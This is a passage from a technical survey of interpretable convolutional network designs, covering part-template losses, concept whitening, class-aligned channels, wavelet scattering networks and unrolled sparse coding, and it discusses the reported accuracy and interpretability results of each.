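 -1   -1/3   -1         -1    -1    -1         -1   -1   -1
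```

A map's fit to a template is scored by multiplying the two position by position and adding up the products. A map with a single value of 6 at the top left scores 6 against the second template. If the same activation is split into a 3 at the top left and a 3 at the bottom right, the score is 3 − 3 = 0, and no other template gives a higher one. Against the negative template, every activation lowers the score, so a blank map fits best.

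The fit determines a probability p(x|T), proportional to e raised to the power of the score. The loss is the negative mutual information between maps and templates:

Loss = − Σ_T p(T) Σ_x p(x|T) · log( p(x|T) / p(x) )

Mutual information measures how much we can learn from a feature map about which template applies. Zhang, Wu and Zhu show that maximising it reduces uncertainty about whether the image shows the filter's own animal and about where on the map the part lies. A filter's own animal is the one whose images activate it most during training.

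The network also uses the templates in its computation. It finds the strongest position in a map, multiplies the map by the template centred there, and replaces negative results with zero. On a 14 × 14 map, this removes everything more than three steps from the peak. The network applies the template even when the part is absent, because at test time it has no label for the animal in the image.

Zhang, Wu and Zhu applied this loss to the top convolution of four older networks and added one more convolution of the same kind above it. They tested the filters on images with annotated animal parts. To calculate a filter's part score, they took the regions corresponding to its strongest 0.5% of activations and measured how often these overlapped a given part by more than 0.2, defined as the shared area divided by the combined area. Each filter gets the score of its best part. They also measured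 how much the distance between a filter's peak and landmarks such as the head varies across images, with less variation being better. The results below are for six animals from the Pascal VOC Part collection, with the ordinary network first in each pair.

| Network | Part score | Variation in distance | Accuracy, one animal against the rest | Accuracy, six animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0.348 → 0.654 | 0.140 → 0.088 | 95.4% → 93.9% | not tested |
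| VGG-M | 0.357 → 0.708 | 0.141 → 0.088 | 96.8% → 94.2% | 81.9% → 88.0% |
| VGG-S | 0.257 → 0.390 | 0.139 → 0.089 | 97.7% → 95.5% | 78.2% → 86.1% |
| VGG-16 | 0.495 → 0.770 | 0.139 → 0.096 | 98.7% → 95.4% | 89.7% → 91.6% |

The filters clearly became more selective, but the part score is a generous measure of whether we can name them. The test divides a bird into only four parts (head, torso, legs and tail), so a filter that responds to beaks and one that responds to eyes could both count as head filters. The mask probably also accounts for some of the gain, because it deletes stray activations before the score is computed. Accuracy fell at telling one animal from the rest, with VGG-16's error rate rising from 1.3% to 4.6%, but improved at sorting six animals. Zhang, Wu and Zhu suggest that clarifying the filters early in training made the rest of the learning easier.

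A longer version of the work, *Interpretable CNNs for Object Classification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2019), states two assumptions behind the loss: each image contains only one target object, and different kinds of animals share no parts, so a dog's eyes and a cat's eyes need different filters. *Towards Fully Interpretable Deep Neural Networks* (Wickramanayake, Hsu and Lee, 2021) describes a result of the first assumption, a photograph of two cats in which one of these filters responds to only one cat's chest. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a learned part may have no name, because a filter can represent a fragment of a part or the place where two parts meet.

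The biggest obstacle to using this loss throughout a network is that it penalises repetition. The edge filter from the first section is readable because it responds to every dark-to-bright edge, but the part loss would train it to respond at only one place in the image, and only for one animal. Zhang, Wu and Zhu treat repeated patterns as textures and edges, so they apply the method only to high layers. They leave filters for textures, and for parts that several animals share, to future work. They also did not test residual networks, whose skip connections tend to put the patterns of several filters into one feature map.

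These filters are hard to compare with those of other methods. Wickramanayake and colleagues note that researchers have measured interpretability in different ways, and that some designs, including ProtoPNet, were introduced without any quantitative test of it. They attribute the variety of measures to the lack of a clear definition of an interpretable feature.

### Turning a layer towards chosen concepts

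In *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition*, Chen, Bei and Rudin (2020) choose the concepts in advance, and the network learns a direction for each one. Their module replaces batch normalisation, a standard step that shifts and rescales each channel to mean 0 and variance 1. Concept whitening does this too, but it also removes the correlations between channels and then rotates the result.

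Let z be the vector of channel values at one position, μ its mean over the data and Σ its covariance matrix, which records how the channels vary together. The module computes

z′ = Qᵀ W (z − μ), with WᵀW = Σ⁻¹ and QᵀQ = I

The matrix W whitens the channels, so each has variance 1 and no two are correlated. The matrix Q is a rotation (or a reflection), which preserves both properties. Chen, Bei and Rudin can therefore use Q to line up the first few channels with the chosen concepts.

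A two-channel example shows why the whitening matters. Suppose both channels have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, so they mostly rise and fall together. After subtracting the mean, a typical bed has the values (2, 1) and a typical person (1, 2). These vectors point in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.8, although they represent different things. Most of what they share is the channels' common variation, which whitening shrinks while enlarging the difference between the channels. A suitable rotation then puts the bed at about (2.24, 0) and the person at about (0, 2.24), so the first channel now represents beds and the second represents people.

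The method finds the rotation Q using a separate set of example images for each concept. It maximises the average value of channel j on the examples of concept j, summed over the concepts. After every 20 batches of classification training, it updates Q towards this objective and leaves everything else fixed. The concept images therefore never directly change the convolutions, which adapt to the rotation only as far as this improves classification.

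Chen, Bei and Rudin tested the module on Places365, a set of photographs of 365 kinds of scene. They took their concepts from MS COCO, a set of photographs in which people have drawn boxes around 80 kinds of everyday object. They replaced one batch normalisation layer in each trained network with the module, then trained for one more pass over the data. With three randomly chosen concepts per run, accuracy fell from 54.5% to 53.9% for ResNet-18 and rose from 54.7% to 54.9% for ResNet-50. Accuracy changed by similarly small amounts for VGG-16 and DenseNet-161.

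They also measured how well the 16th layer of ResNet-18 separated seven concepts. For each pair of concepts, they divided the average similarity between images of different concepts by the average similarity between images of the same concept. A ratio near 1 means that the layer hardly separates the two. The average ratio was 0.94 in the ordinary network and 0.35 with whitening. A third network, trained to classify the concepts in designated channels but not whitened, still averaged 0.85. This supports Rudin and colleagues' objection that accurate concept classifiers need not separate the concepts.

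Seven concepts still cover only a small part of a late ResNet-18 layer, which has 512 channels. The other 505 are uncorrelated with the named ones, but training doesn't assign them a meaning, and the next layer can use them freely. Naming all 512 would require 512 sets of example images, and training would have to load samples from every set, which Rudin and colleagues expect to take a long time.

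Complete decorrelation may not be desirable. Aeroplanes and sky usually appear together, so accurate channels for the two would be correlated, but whitening forces channels to be uncorrelated. Chen, Bei and Rudin suggest allowing correlations within groups of channels that share a general topic, while keeping the groups uncorrelated with each other.

The module also does not make the convolution before it any easier to interpret. The product QᵀW multiplies the channel vector at every position by one fixed matrix, as a 1×1 convolution does. For 512 channels, this matrix has 262,144 entries. The named channels therefore come from an extra round of channel mixing applied after the original filters.

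### What an "aeroplane" channel means in layer 2

Chen, Bei and Rudin tried the same concepts at different depths. The ten images that most strongly activated the "airplane" channel all showed aeroplanes in the 16th layer, but in the second layer the top ten showed white or grey objects on a blue background. The second layer's "bed" channel responded to warm colours, and its "person" channel responded to dark backgrounds with vertical streaks of light.

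These results directly demonstrate the hierarchy problem. Two layers cannot recognise an aeroplane, so the rotation finds whatever simple pattern goes with aeroplanes in the example images. The channel may well stand for something a person can name, but the correct name is "pale thing on blue", not "aeroplane", and someone has to look at the images to discover this. The patterns in the early layers also often changed when Chen, Bei and Rudin summarised a feature map in another way, such as by its maximum instead of its average.

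The researchers regard these patterns as discoveries, which seems fair, since they show what crude evidence for an object is available early on. In one example, a photograph of a blue bed ranks higher on "airplane" than on "bed" in the early layers, and the order reverses in the deeper ones. However, the researchers whitened one layer at a time, so each point on this path comes from a separately adapted network. The path therefore shows what the layers of such a network can represent at each depth, but not how a single network with readable channels in every layer would process the image.

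Concept whitening gives only indirect information about how the named channels contribute to a decision. To measure a channel's importance, Chen, Bei and Rudin shuffle its values between images and divide the resulting loss by the original loss. A ratio near 1 means the channel hardly matters. The "airplane" channel mattered a great deal for recognising airfields and hardly at all for bedrooms. This measurement is useful, but it is post hoc and leaves the later layers unexplained.

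A test on medical images shows how hard it is to choose concepts. Chen, Bei and Rudin used "age under 20" and "size at least 10 mm" as concepts for 9,058 images of skin lesions because the dataset happened to record them. Rudin and colleagues later wrote that the recorded attributes might not include the key concept the model used to recognise malignant lesions. In Duke Today's *accurate neural network computer vision without black box* (2020), Rudin said the method had "revealed a shortcoming in the dataset". That is useful, but it also means the named channels did not explain the diagnosis.

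One way to get more names is to take them from text. CCNN, a network by Wickramanayake and colleagues, adds a layer whose channels learn to match phrases in written descriptions of the images. Its decisions are weighted sums of these phrases. This makes it less work to draw up a list of names, but the named channels are again confined to a single layer near the top.

### Keeping each class in its own channels

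Another strategy is to name the channels after the classes. In *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, Farvardin and Chapman (2026) describe an earlier version, the Class-Specific Gate of 2020, which encourages each late filter to respond to only a few classes. They expect this network to have difficulty converging because it must learn which filter belongs to which class during training. Their design, Feature-Align CNN, fixes the assignment before training and is designed to preserve it through every layer.

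In an ordinary network, channel 137 in one layer has no particular relation to channel 137 in the next. Skip connections provide some continuity, but the newly computed part can be large enough to swamp what they carry over. Feature-Align CNN limits the new part with a dampened skip connection:

X_L = ReLU( (1 − 1/L) · X_(L−1) + (1/L) · tanh(F(X_(L−1))) )

Here X_L is the output of layer L and F is the layer's convolutional block. The function tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. If we multiply both sides by L, the effect is easier to see:

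L · X_L = ReLU( (L − 1) · X_(L−1) + tanh(F(X_(L−1))) )

The quantity L · X_L is a running total for each channel and position. Each layer can raise or lower it by at most 1, and it never falls below zero. In a 24-layer network, each layer can therefore change the total by at most 1/24 of its possible maximum. Farvardin and Chapman prove that this still holds after pooling reduces the maps to a common size.

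At the top of the network, a pooling head replaces the usual layer of learned weights. With 600 channels and 100 classes, the first six channels belong to the first class, the next six to the second, and so on. A class's score is the average value across its six channel maps, divided by the sum of those averages across all classes. Averaging the six maps position by position gives a heat map of where the class's score came from. Farvardin and Chapman prove that Grad-CAM, a popular saliency method, would produce the same heat map. Grad-CAM weights each channel map by how strongly it influences the class score, and here that influence is the same for all six of the class's own maps and zero for the rest.

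They trained the network on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain tiny photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and on ImageNet-100, which contains larger photographs from 100 randomly selected ImageNet classes. The minimal training recipe leaves out momentum and weight decay, two common aids to training that the standard recipe includes.

| Network | Recipe | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
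| Feature-Align CNN, pooling head | minimal | 93.13% | 77.03% | 81.78% |
| Feature-Align CNN, ordinary linear head | minimal | 93.80% | 75.32% | 77.50% |
| Same layers, ordinary skips and linear head | minimal | 92.97% | 75.07% | 76.98% |
| ResNet-18 | minimal | 93.57% | 73.96% | 77.74% |
| ResNet-50 | minimal | 91.50% | 72.45% | 76.76% |
| ResNet-18 | standard | 94.89% | 77.31% | 83.44% |
| ResNet-50 | standard | 94.49% | 78.10% | 82.96% |

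Trained with the minimal recipe, the full design beats both ResNets on the two 100-class datasets, but it scores 1.1 to 1.8 points below the better ResNet trained with the standard recipe. The comparison doesn't include Feature-Align CNN trained with the standard recipe, so the gap could come from the training, the design or both. On ImageNet-100, nearly all of the improvement over the version with ordinary skips comes from the pooling head, which adds more than four points.

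Farvardin and Chapman tested the heat maps by removing pixels from ImageNet-100 photographs and measuring accuracy. They say they removed the most important pixels first, but their discussion of the results makes sense only if they removed the least important first, so that a good map keeps accuracy high for longer. They compared the maps with RISE and K-Occlusion, two slower methods that repeatedly cover parts of the image and record how the answer changes. RISE and K-Occlusion did best when up to 20% of the pixels were missing. The methods were about equal between 40% and 60%, and beyond that Feature-Align CNN did better than K-Occlusion. All of them did better than removing pixels at random. Maps from layer 18 did worse than those from the last layer, which suggests that the final maps' readability extends only partly into the middle of the network.

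In one photograph of a stork, the "stork" maps in the early layers also respond to the grass. This response fades after layer 9, and from layer 12 on the maps concentrate on the bird. A viewer can see roughly how many layers the network needs to separate the stork from its background. Part filters and concept whitening don't show this within a single network.

But a stork map shows only where the network finds evidence for a stork, not whether that evidence is a long bill, white feathers or thin legs. The six stork channels might respond to six different properties or all to the same one, since the design doesn't require them to differ. The maps also cannot show evidence against a class, because their values are never negative.

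The guarantee of gradual change makes changes easy to watch, but it doesn't ensure that a channel keeps its meaning. Halfway through the network, a channel's running total is at most 12, and the remaining 12 layers can reduce it to zero or build up a completely different pattern. Contrary to Farvardin and Chapman's claim, the alignment also doesn't begin with the pixels, because in the first layer 1/L equals 1 and the part carried over is multiplied by zero. This is in a way unavoidable, since three colour channels cannot line up with 600 class channels.

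The mixing between channels also remains. Each block F can combine all 600 channels, which gives 360,000 pairs of input and output channels to explain in every layer. The early layers presumably still need to detect edges and textures that many classes share, even though all of their channels are nominally reserved for particular classes. We therefore expect an early "stork" channel to detect many features that have nothing to do with storks.

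### A network with no unnamed channels

On a simple enough task, every channel can be named. In *The Definitions of Interpretability and Learning of Interpretable Models*, Pan and Zhang (2021) took the digits 1, 4 and 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and painted each one red, green or blue. The network had to identify both the digit and its colour, which makes nine classes. It had a single convolution with five channels, followed by a ReLU, pooling and a linear layer. After training, the five channels matched the five patterns the task was built from: red, green, blue, horizontal lines and vertical lines. The network classified 98.6% of the test images correctly, compared with 98.5% for the same network with ordinary training.

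Under Pan and Zhang's strict definition, a model is interpretable to a person, for a given input, if each of its intermediate results closely matches a step in some process by which the person could reach the answer. They concede that nobody can check this directly, because we can't write down the processes by which people recognise a digit. In practice, they ask a user to look at each channel's feature maps on sample images and decide whether the channel corresponds to something meaningful.

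Training proceeds one layer at a time, in rounds:

1. The network trains on the task, with a penalty that keeps most activations near zero.
2. The user inspects the channels in the current layer and accepts the meaningful ones, whose weights then stay fixed.
3. The remaining channels train again, with an extra penalty for being correlated with the accepted ones.

The rounds end when the user has accepted every channel or finds no more to accept. In the second case, some channels remain unreadable, so the procedure does not guarantee success.

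For a blue 1, the network's decision comes from the channels for blue and for vertical lines. We can trace this explanation further down than in any of the larger networks above. The filters act directly on pixels and have only 375 weights in total, so a person can draw all five as small coloured patches and see how they produce their responses. The linear layer is slightly harder to interpret. A 4 and a 7 both contain horizontal and roughly vertical strokes, so that layer must also use the strokes' positions.

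Even here, the names describe the channels only on normal images. Pan and Zhang attacked the network with noise designed to change its answers. The weakest noise reduced its accuracy to 32.1%, still much better than 8.8% for the ordinary network and 19.0% for one trained with only the penalty on activations. Noise twice as strong reduced it to 3.7%, about the same as the other two networks. A person who relied on colours and strokes would not be fooled so easily, so the "vertical line" channel must also respond to patterns that no one would call a vertical line. The user had no chance to see these patterns among the sample digits.

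Several features of this task made it possible to name every channel. The researchers built the images from a short list of patterns, so they knew the right concepts in advance and could give the network the same number of channels as patterns. All five patterns are simple enough for one layer to detect, so hierarchy is not a problem. One person can also inspect all five channels several times.

The difficulties start when the task becomes slightly more realistic. Pan and Zhang used two convolutions, with 10 and 20 channels, on the full set of ten digits without colour. Accuracy was 98.4%, the same as with ordinary training. They show first-layer channels for lines at various angles and second-layer channels for corners and curves, but only a selection, so we can't tell from the pictures whether all 30 are readable.

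A photograph classifier is much larger. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its 13 convolutions, and a user would have to judge all of them, often more than once. Many would respond to patterns that are harder to recognise than a vertical line, and the user would have no list of true patterns to check them against. Rejecting every channel without an obvious name might also remove information that the network needs. This was not a problem on the coloured digits, because five nameable patterns were enough to solve the task, but no one knows whether nameable patterns are enough for photographs.

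## Can the filters be chosen in advance so that each one is already understood?

We know what the edge filter in the first section detects without studying it, because someone chose its nine weights to detect edges. A network could use filters chosen this way in every layer and learn only how to combine their outputs. The best-developed version of this idea is the wavelet scattering transform, which has the layers of a convolutional network but no learned filters.

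### Wavelet, modulus, average

A wavelet is a small filter shaped like a short burst of waves that fades away from the middle. Its weights sum to zero, so its output is zero in areas of uniform brightness. Each wavelet has a direction and a scale, which sets the width of its waves. It responds to edges and stripes of roughly that width and direction.

Scattering networks mostly use complex wavelets, which are pairs of ordinary filters whose waves are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the two filters give a and b at some position, the network keeps the modulus, √(a² + b²). When a stripe moves by a pixel, a and b can change a lot, but one tends to grow as the other shrinks, so the modulus changes much less. The modulus measures how strong the pattern is, and the network discards the phase, which gives the exact position of the pattern's crests.

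The network then averages each map of moduli over a neighbourhood. This makes the result even less sensitive to position, but it also blurs out detail. To recover some of the detail, the network applies wider wavelets to the map of moduli, takes the modulus again, and averages afterwards. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Network Classification by Scattering and Homotopy Dictionary Learning*, write the resulting second-order coefficient as

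S(u; j, θ, j′, θ′) = ( | |x ⋆ ψ(j, θ)| ⋆ ψ(j′, θ′) | ⋆ φ_J )(2^J · u), with j′ > j

Here x is the image, ⋆ stands for convolution, and ψ(j, θ) is the wavelet with direction θ and a width proportional to 2^j. The filter φ_J averages over a region about 2^J pixels wide, using bell-shaped weights, and u is a position on the resulting coarser grid. In a photograph of a striped shirt, the inner modulus might measure the strength of the fine stripes, and the outer modulus might measure how much that strength varies from fold to fold.

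*Deep Haar Scattering Networks* (Cheng, Chen and Mallat, 2015) describes a version that uses only additions, subtractions and absolute values. An example using the same operations can be worked by hand. It starts with eight values in a ring, so that the last is next to the first. The fine wavelet subtracts each value from the next one. The coarse wavelet acts on the absolute values of these differences, and subtracts the sum of two neighbours from the sum of the following two.

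```
                 signal            fine, absolute    mean   coarse, absolute   mean
regular          4 4 0 0 4 4 0 0   0 4 0 4 0 4 0 4    2     0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0     0
uneven           4 0 4 4 4 0 0 0   4 4 0 0 4 0 0 4    2     8 0 4 4 0 8 4 4     4
uneven, moved    0 4 0 4 4 4 0 0   4 4 4 0 0 4 0 0    2     4 8 0 4 4 0 8 4     4
```

In the second row, the fine values begin 4, 4, 0, 0, so the first coarse value is (0 + 0) − (4 + 4) = −8, or 8 without its sign. The third row is the same signal moved one step to the right, so all its intermediate values move too, and both averages stay the same. The regular and uneven stripes have the same average brightness. They also have the same first-order average, because both contain four edges. Only their second-order averages differ, because these depend on how the edges are spaced.

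The absolute value is essential because the signed differences around a ring always sum to zero, so every first-order average would be zero without it. The invariance is exact here because the average covers the whole ring. On a photograph, the network averages over windows, so its output stays roughly unchanged only when the shift is small compared with the window.

Every channel of a scattering network therefore has an exact definition, so the questions about response and mechanism can be answered before any training. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues use four scales and eight directions on colour photographs. Each colour has one plain average, 128 first-order channels (four scales, eight directions and four phases) and 384 second-order channels, which makes 1,539 channels across the three colours. These definitions aren't quite names, however, because few people would use a phrase like "fine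 vertical texture whose strength varies horizontally at a coarser scale" to describe a picture.

### How far fixed filters go on photographs

Early scattering networks worked well on handwritten digits and textures. *Deep Roto-Translation Scattering for Object Classification* (2014) reports that they were not powerful enough for photographs of objects, even CIFAR's tiny images. The paper added wavelets that run across directions as well as positions, and reached an accuracy comparable to that of methods that learn their features without labels, but lower than that of networks trained with labels.

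ImageNet, with 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, is a much harder test. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues applied a fixed scattering transform to it and compared several ways of processing the output. A year later, in *Separation and Concentration in Deep Networks*, Zarka, Guth and Mallat (2020) kept the wavelets fixed but added learned channel mixing at every scale. The table combines results from both papers. "Within five" means the right class was among the network's five best guesses.

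| Network | Learned below the classifier | First guess | Within five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattering, linear classifier | Nothing | 27.0% | 45.9% |
| Scattering, classifier with two hidden layers | Nothing | 42.0% | 65.3% |
| Scattering, then sparse coding | One dictionary and one convolution | 59.2% | 81.0% |
| AlexNet | Everything | 56.5% | 79.1% |
| Scattering with learned projections | Channel mixing | 57.7% | 79.5% |
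| The same with thresholding | More channel mixing | 70.3% | 89.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Everything | 69.8% | 89.1% |

Accuracy is poor when nothing below the classifier is learned, but with enough learned mixing, a 12-layer network slightly outperforms ResNet-18 without learning any spatial patterns. The same design also outperformed the small ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, with 92.4% against 91.2%. These are modest baselines, though. Zarka, Thiry and colleagues report 94.1% top-5 accuracy for ResNet-152, a much deeper network of the same family, and neither paper shows fixed filters reaching that level.

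In *Phase Collapse in Neural Networks* (2022), Guth, Zarka and Mallat asked which part of the fixed computation matters most. Each layer of their network applies fixed wavelets, takes the modulus of the results and keeps a blurred copy of the input. The network learns only the matrices that mix the channels. Slides by Guth report that this design reaches ResNet-18's accuracy with 11 layers and no learned biases. Replacing the modulus with thresholding that preserves the phase lowered accuracy considerably.

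Guth and colleagues conclude that discarding the phase is both sufficient and necessary for this accuracy. They call it necessary because the alternatives they tried did worse, which doesn't rule out every other design. Still, the result suggests that the ReLUs in ordinary networks may be doing something similar. Since ReLU(a) + ReLU(−a) = |a|, a trained network with pairs of opposite filters could compute something close to a modulus, which would be missed by looking at one filter at a time.

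### What the learned mixing does

Zarka, Guth and Mallat's network repeats the same block at six scales:

1. Fixed wavelets turn each channel into 33 channels, one of them a blurred copy and the other 32 covering eight directions and four phases. A ReLU follows on those 32.
2. A learned 1×1 convolution, called a projection, reduces the result to between 64 and 512 channels.
3. Another learned 1×1 convolution expands the channels, a threshold sets small values to zero, and the transpose of the same matrix brings the number of channels back down.

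Zarka and colleagues can explain what these steps are for. Suppose that one texture alternates between −1 and 1 and another between −3 and 3. Both average to zero, so no linear rule based on the average can separate them. After taking absolute values, the averages are 1 and 3. The wavelets and ReLUs separate the classes in this way. The thresholding then reduces the variation within each class by removing small values. Zarka and colleagues prove versions of both claims under simplified assumptions about the data. On CIFAR-10, the ratio of the distance between class averages to the spread within classes rose from 1.8 at the input to 40 after the eighth layer, though it did not rise at every step.

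This explains the purpose of a whole layer, but not why one particular channel should count towards another. In the first block, a person could still list what goes into each output. Three colours with 33 channels each give 99 inputs with exact definitions, and each of the 64 outputs is a weighted sum of them. In the second block, the wavelets act on these sums, and the next projection mixes the results again. After several layers of mixing, the original definitions are hard to trace, and we have the same problem as with channel 137, whose meaning depends on everything below it.

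The channel mixing is also very large. In the last block, the wavelets expand 512 channels to 16,896, and projecting these back to 512 takes about 8.7 million weights. The ImageNet network has 31.2 million learned parameters in total, compared with 11.7 million for ResNet-18. Fixing the spatial filters has removed the weights that are easiest to interpret and left more of the difficult ones. This is consistent with the first section, where channel mixing made up 97% of the weights in a split layer.

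One could also fix the mixing in advance. In the original scattering transform, it follows simple rules, such as averaging over the four phases. The 2014 wavelets across directions are another fixed rule, suited to classes that look the same when rotated. Zarka and colleagues report that replacing the fixed rules with learned projections reduced the top-5 error on ImageNet from 54.1% to 20.5%. The learned version also used six scales instead of four, so the mixing may not account for all of the improvement. Their paper lists the mathematical properties of the learned matrices as a major open question.

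### Trained filters that fall into a few shapes

Trained networks sometimes learn filters similar to wavelets, so using fixed wavelets is a less arbitrary restriction than it might seem. The similarity is easiest to see in networks like MobileNet, which split the convolution into a spatial step and a mixing step.

*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Kiasari et al., 2025) studies filters from ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that uses such a split. Clustering the trained filters by shape had yielded eight typical ones, known as "master key filters". The paper models these by smoothing the feature map with a discrete bell curve, then taking differences between neighbouring positions, which approximates a derivative.

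As a rough one-dimensional example, smoothing with the weights 1, 2, 1 and then applying the edge filter −1, 0, 1 is equivalent to applying the single filter −1, −2, 0, 2, 1. This filter detects the same kind of edge but is less sensitive to noise in single pixels than the edge filter alone. Knowing the two steps is enough to explain its five weights.

The idealised filters looked similar to the learned ones, but a stronger test is to use them in a network. Kiasari and colleagues report that a reduced version of ConvNeXt with only eight such filters was almost as accurate on ImageNet as the same network with filters trained from scratch. A person who knows those eight shapes could therefore understand all the spatial filters in that network. However, the shapes came from trained filters, so the experiment doesn't show that a designer would have guessed them.

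The eight filters cannot explain what a deep channel responds to, because the same edge filter means something different when applied to brightness than when applied to a channel that responds to fur. Considering the spatial and mixing steps separately can be misleading. *Depthwise Convolution is All You Need for Learning Multiple Visual Domains* (2019) matched channels in the 18th, 20th and 22nd convolutional layers of a split ResNet-26 to labelled concepts. Channels produced by the spatial step matched parts and objects, while those produced by the mixing step matched only textures.

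A spatial filter that is a simple difference or blur can't detect objects on its own, because it receives only a single channel and can't combine unrelated inputs into a dog's head. Most of the selectivity must already be present in that channel, which earlier mixing has helped to produce. The comparison identifies the points in the network where channels happen to match labels, but it doesn't explain the mixing weights.

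### When only the architecture follows an algorithm

If neither names nor fixed rules make the mixing readable, perhaps we can understand it as part of a known algorithm. Sparse coding is the standard example. Its aim is to describe a vector β as a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary D, whose columns are the patterns. The amounts α must be non-negative and should minimise

½ ‖Dα − β‖² + λ · Σ_m α_m

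The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, and the second penalises using a lot of patterns. A computer can find α by repeating a simple step, which Zarka, Thiry and colleagues write as

α_n = ReLU( α_(n−1) + Dᵀ(β − D·α_(n−1)) − λ_n )

Inside the brackets, β − D·α_(n−1) is the part of β not reproduced by the current amounts, and multiplying by Dᵀ measures how much each pattern resembles this remainder. The threshold λ_n falls from step to step. Each step consists of a linear operation, a bias and a ReLU, so it can serve as one layer of a network. Turning the steps into layers is called unrolling.

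Suppose the dictionary contains the patterns (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and β is (3, 4), which is five times (0.6, 0.8). The overlaps are 3 with (1, 0) and 5 with (0.6, 0.8), so a single comparison would suggest that both patterns are present. With a threshold of 3, the first layer gives the amounts 0 and 2. These account for (1.2, 1.6), leaving a remainder of (1.8, 2.4), whose overlaps are 1.8 and 3. Adding these overlaps to the current amounts gives 1.8 and 5, and with a threshold of 2, the second layer outputs 0 and 3. As the threshold continues to fall gradually, the second amount approaches 5 and the first stays at zero. The later layers have a clear purpose, which is to keep a pattern from being counted as present only because it overlaps with another.

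In Zarka, Thiry and colleagues' network, β is a vector of scattering values at one position, reduced from 1,539 numbers to 256 by a learned 3×3 convolution. Omitting this reduction, or replacing it with one learned without labels, lowered accuracy by less than two points. The dictionary has 2,048 patterns, and 12 layers estimate the amount of each pattern. Only about 4% of these amounts end up above zero. They also checked that the network solves the problem. After 12 layers, its relative squared error against the exact solution was 0.02, compared with 0.23 and 0.45 for two standard procedures after the same number of steps.

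They then trained a separate matrix W in place of Dᵀ. Accuracy within five guesses rose from 81.0% to 83.7%, but the output was no longer close to minimising the objective. The network still had the layout of a sparse-coding algorithm, so someone who saw only the diagram might have wrongly described it as one.

Even with the two matrices tied together, the account shows only that the layers look for a small set of patterns, which would be equally true of any other dictionary. It doesn't explain what pattern 700 is or why a photograph of a boat contains it. *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (Zhang, von Seeger et al., 2026) calls this generic algorithmic interpretability, because one explanation covers every possible setting of the weights. One of its examples is the account of convolutional networks as sparse coding by Papyan, Romano and Elad (2017). Specific algorithmic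 interpretability requires an explanation that depends on the values of the trained weights and identifies the particular algorithm they carry out.

The distinction also applies to the papers from the first section that call a network algorithmically transparent if its procedure from input to output is known. Knowing that procedure would give a generic understanding of the network at best.

### Training that stays close to a known algorithm

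Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues try to achieve the specific kind by starting with weights that already implement a known algorithm and limiting how far training can move them. They chose textures, such as bark or woven cloth, because a good theory describes what the algorithm should compute. The theory treats a texture image as a sample from a random process whose local statistics are the same everywhere, so averaging over one large image estimates the process's statistics. Scattering coefficients are averages of this type. In the ring example, the value 4 would estimate how unevenly the process spaces its edges.

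Zhang and colleagues tested whether these statistics capture what a texture looks like by adjusting the pixels of random noise until its scattering averages matched those of a real texture. For colour images, they also matched the correlations between colours and adjusted the final range of brightness. The results resembled the originals, though with a different arrangement of details. The researchers judged the resemblance by eye, so this evidence is only suggestive.

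For classification, they built a convolutional network with four to six blocks, four wavelet directions and 5×5 filters. In its initial state, it computes the scattering transform exactly:

- The weights that connect a channel to its own outputs are the wavelets.
- The weights that connect it to the outputs of other channels exist, but all are zero.

Training then has two phases. In the first, only the linear classifier at the top is trained. In the second, all the weights can change, including those set to zero, so the network can start to mix channels within a limited group. The loss in this phase is the usual penalty for wrong answers plus λ times a measure of the distance between the filter weights and their starting values. With λ = 0 the weights can move freely, and a very large λ would keep them where they began.

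There is also a statistical reason to stay close. Zhang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much worse a network can do on new images than on its training images. The limit is proportional to R/√M, where R is the largest distance the weights may move and M is the number of training images. They use the limit to guide design but don't calculate it for their trained networks. In their experiments, shorter distances tended to go with smaller gaps between training and test accuracy.

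They tested the network on four image datasets. DTD has 5,640 pictures in 47 texture classes, EuroSAT has satellite images of land use, MinC-2500 shows materials in everyday scenes, and SuroTex is a large set of surface textures. They compared the network with fixed scattering, with the same network started from random weights, and with Zarka, Guth and Mallat's design, which learns the mixing and keeps the wavelets fixed. The figures are test accuracies in per cent, averaged over repeated runs.

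| Images and share of training data used | Fixed scattering | Random start | Scattering start, λ = 0 | Scattering start, λ = 1 | Fixed wavelets, learned mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTD, 10% | 17.2 | 11.1 | 19.3 | 19.1 | 6.9 |
| DTD, all | 35.4 | 34.1 | 43.3 | 40.8 | 21.9 |
| EuroSAT, 0.5% | 27.8 | 45.4 | 64.8 | 62.8 | 43.9 |
| EuroSAT, all | 87.1 | 92.0 | 94.5 | 92.0 | 92.0 |
| MinC-2500, 0.2% | 9.0 | 11.9 | 15.6 | 15.5 | 15.0 |
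| MinC-2500, 1% | 20.3 | 19.5 | 24.1 | 22.4 | 25.6 |
| MinC-2500, 10% | 33.5 | 33.9 | 40.7 | 39.0 | 51.4 |
| MinC-2500, all | 40.6 | 55.4 | 57.2 | 50.0 | 69.6 |
| SuroTex, 2% | 34.7 | 49.0 | 60.1 | 58.9 | 55.8 |
| SuroTex, 5% | 55.1 | 77.9 | 82.4 | 80.6 | 82.7 |
| SuroTex, all | 94.6 | 98.8 | 98.9 | 97.6 | 99.5 |

The scattering start helps most when there is little data. At the 2% setting on SuroTex, with one training image per class, the network classified about 60% of the test images correctly. On EuroSAT, with eight or nine images per class, it scored almost 20 points higher than the same network with a random start. On DTD, it also did much better than the network with learned mixing, which fitted nearly all its training images but misclassified most new ones.

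It does clearly worse on MinC-2500, whose images are the least like pure textures. There, the network with learned mixing is ahead from 1% of the training data onwards, and by 12 points with all of it. On SuroTex, the network with learned mixing is also ahead from 5% onwards, but only slightly.

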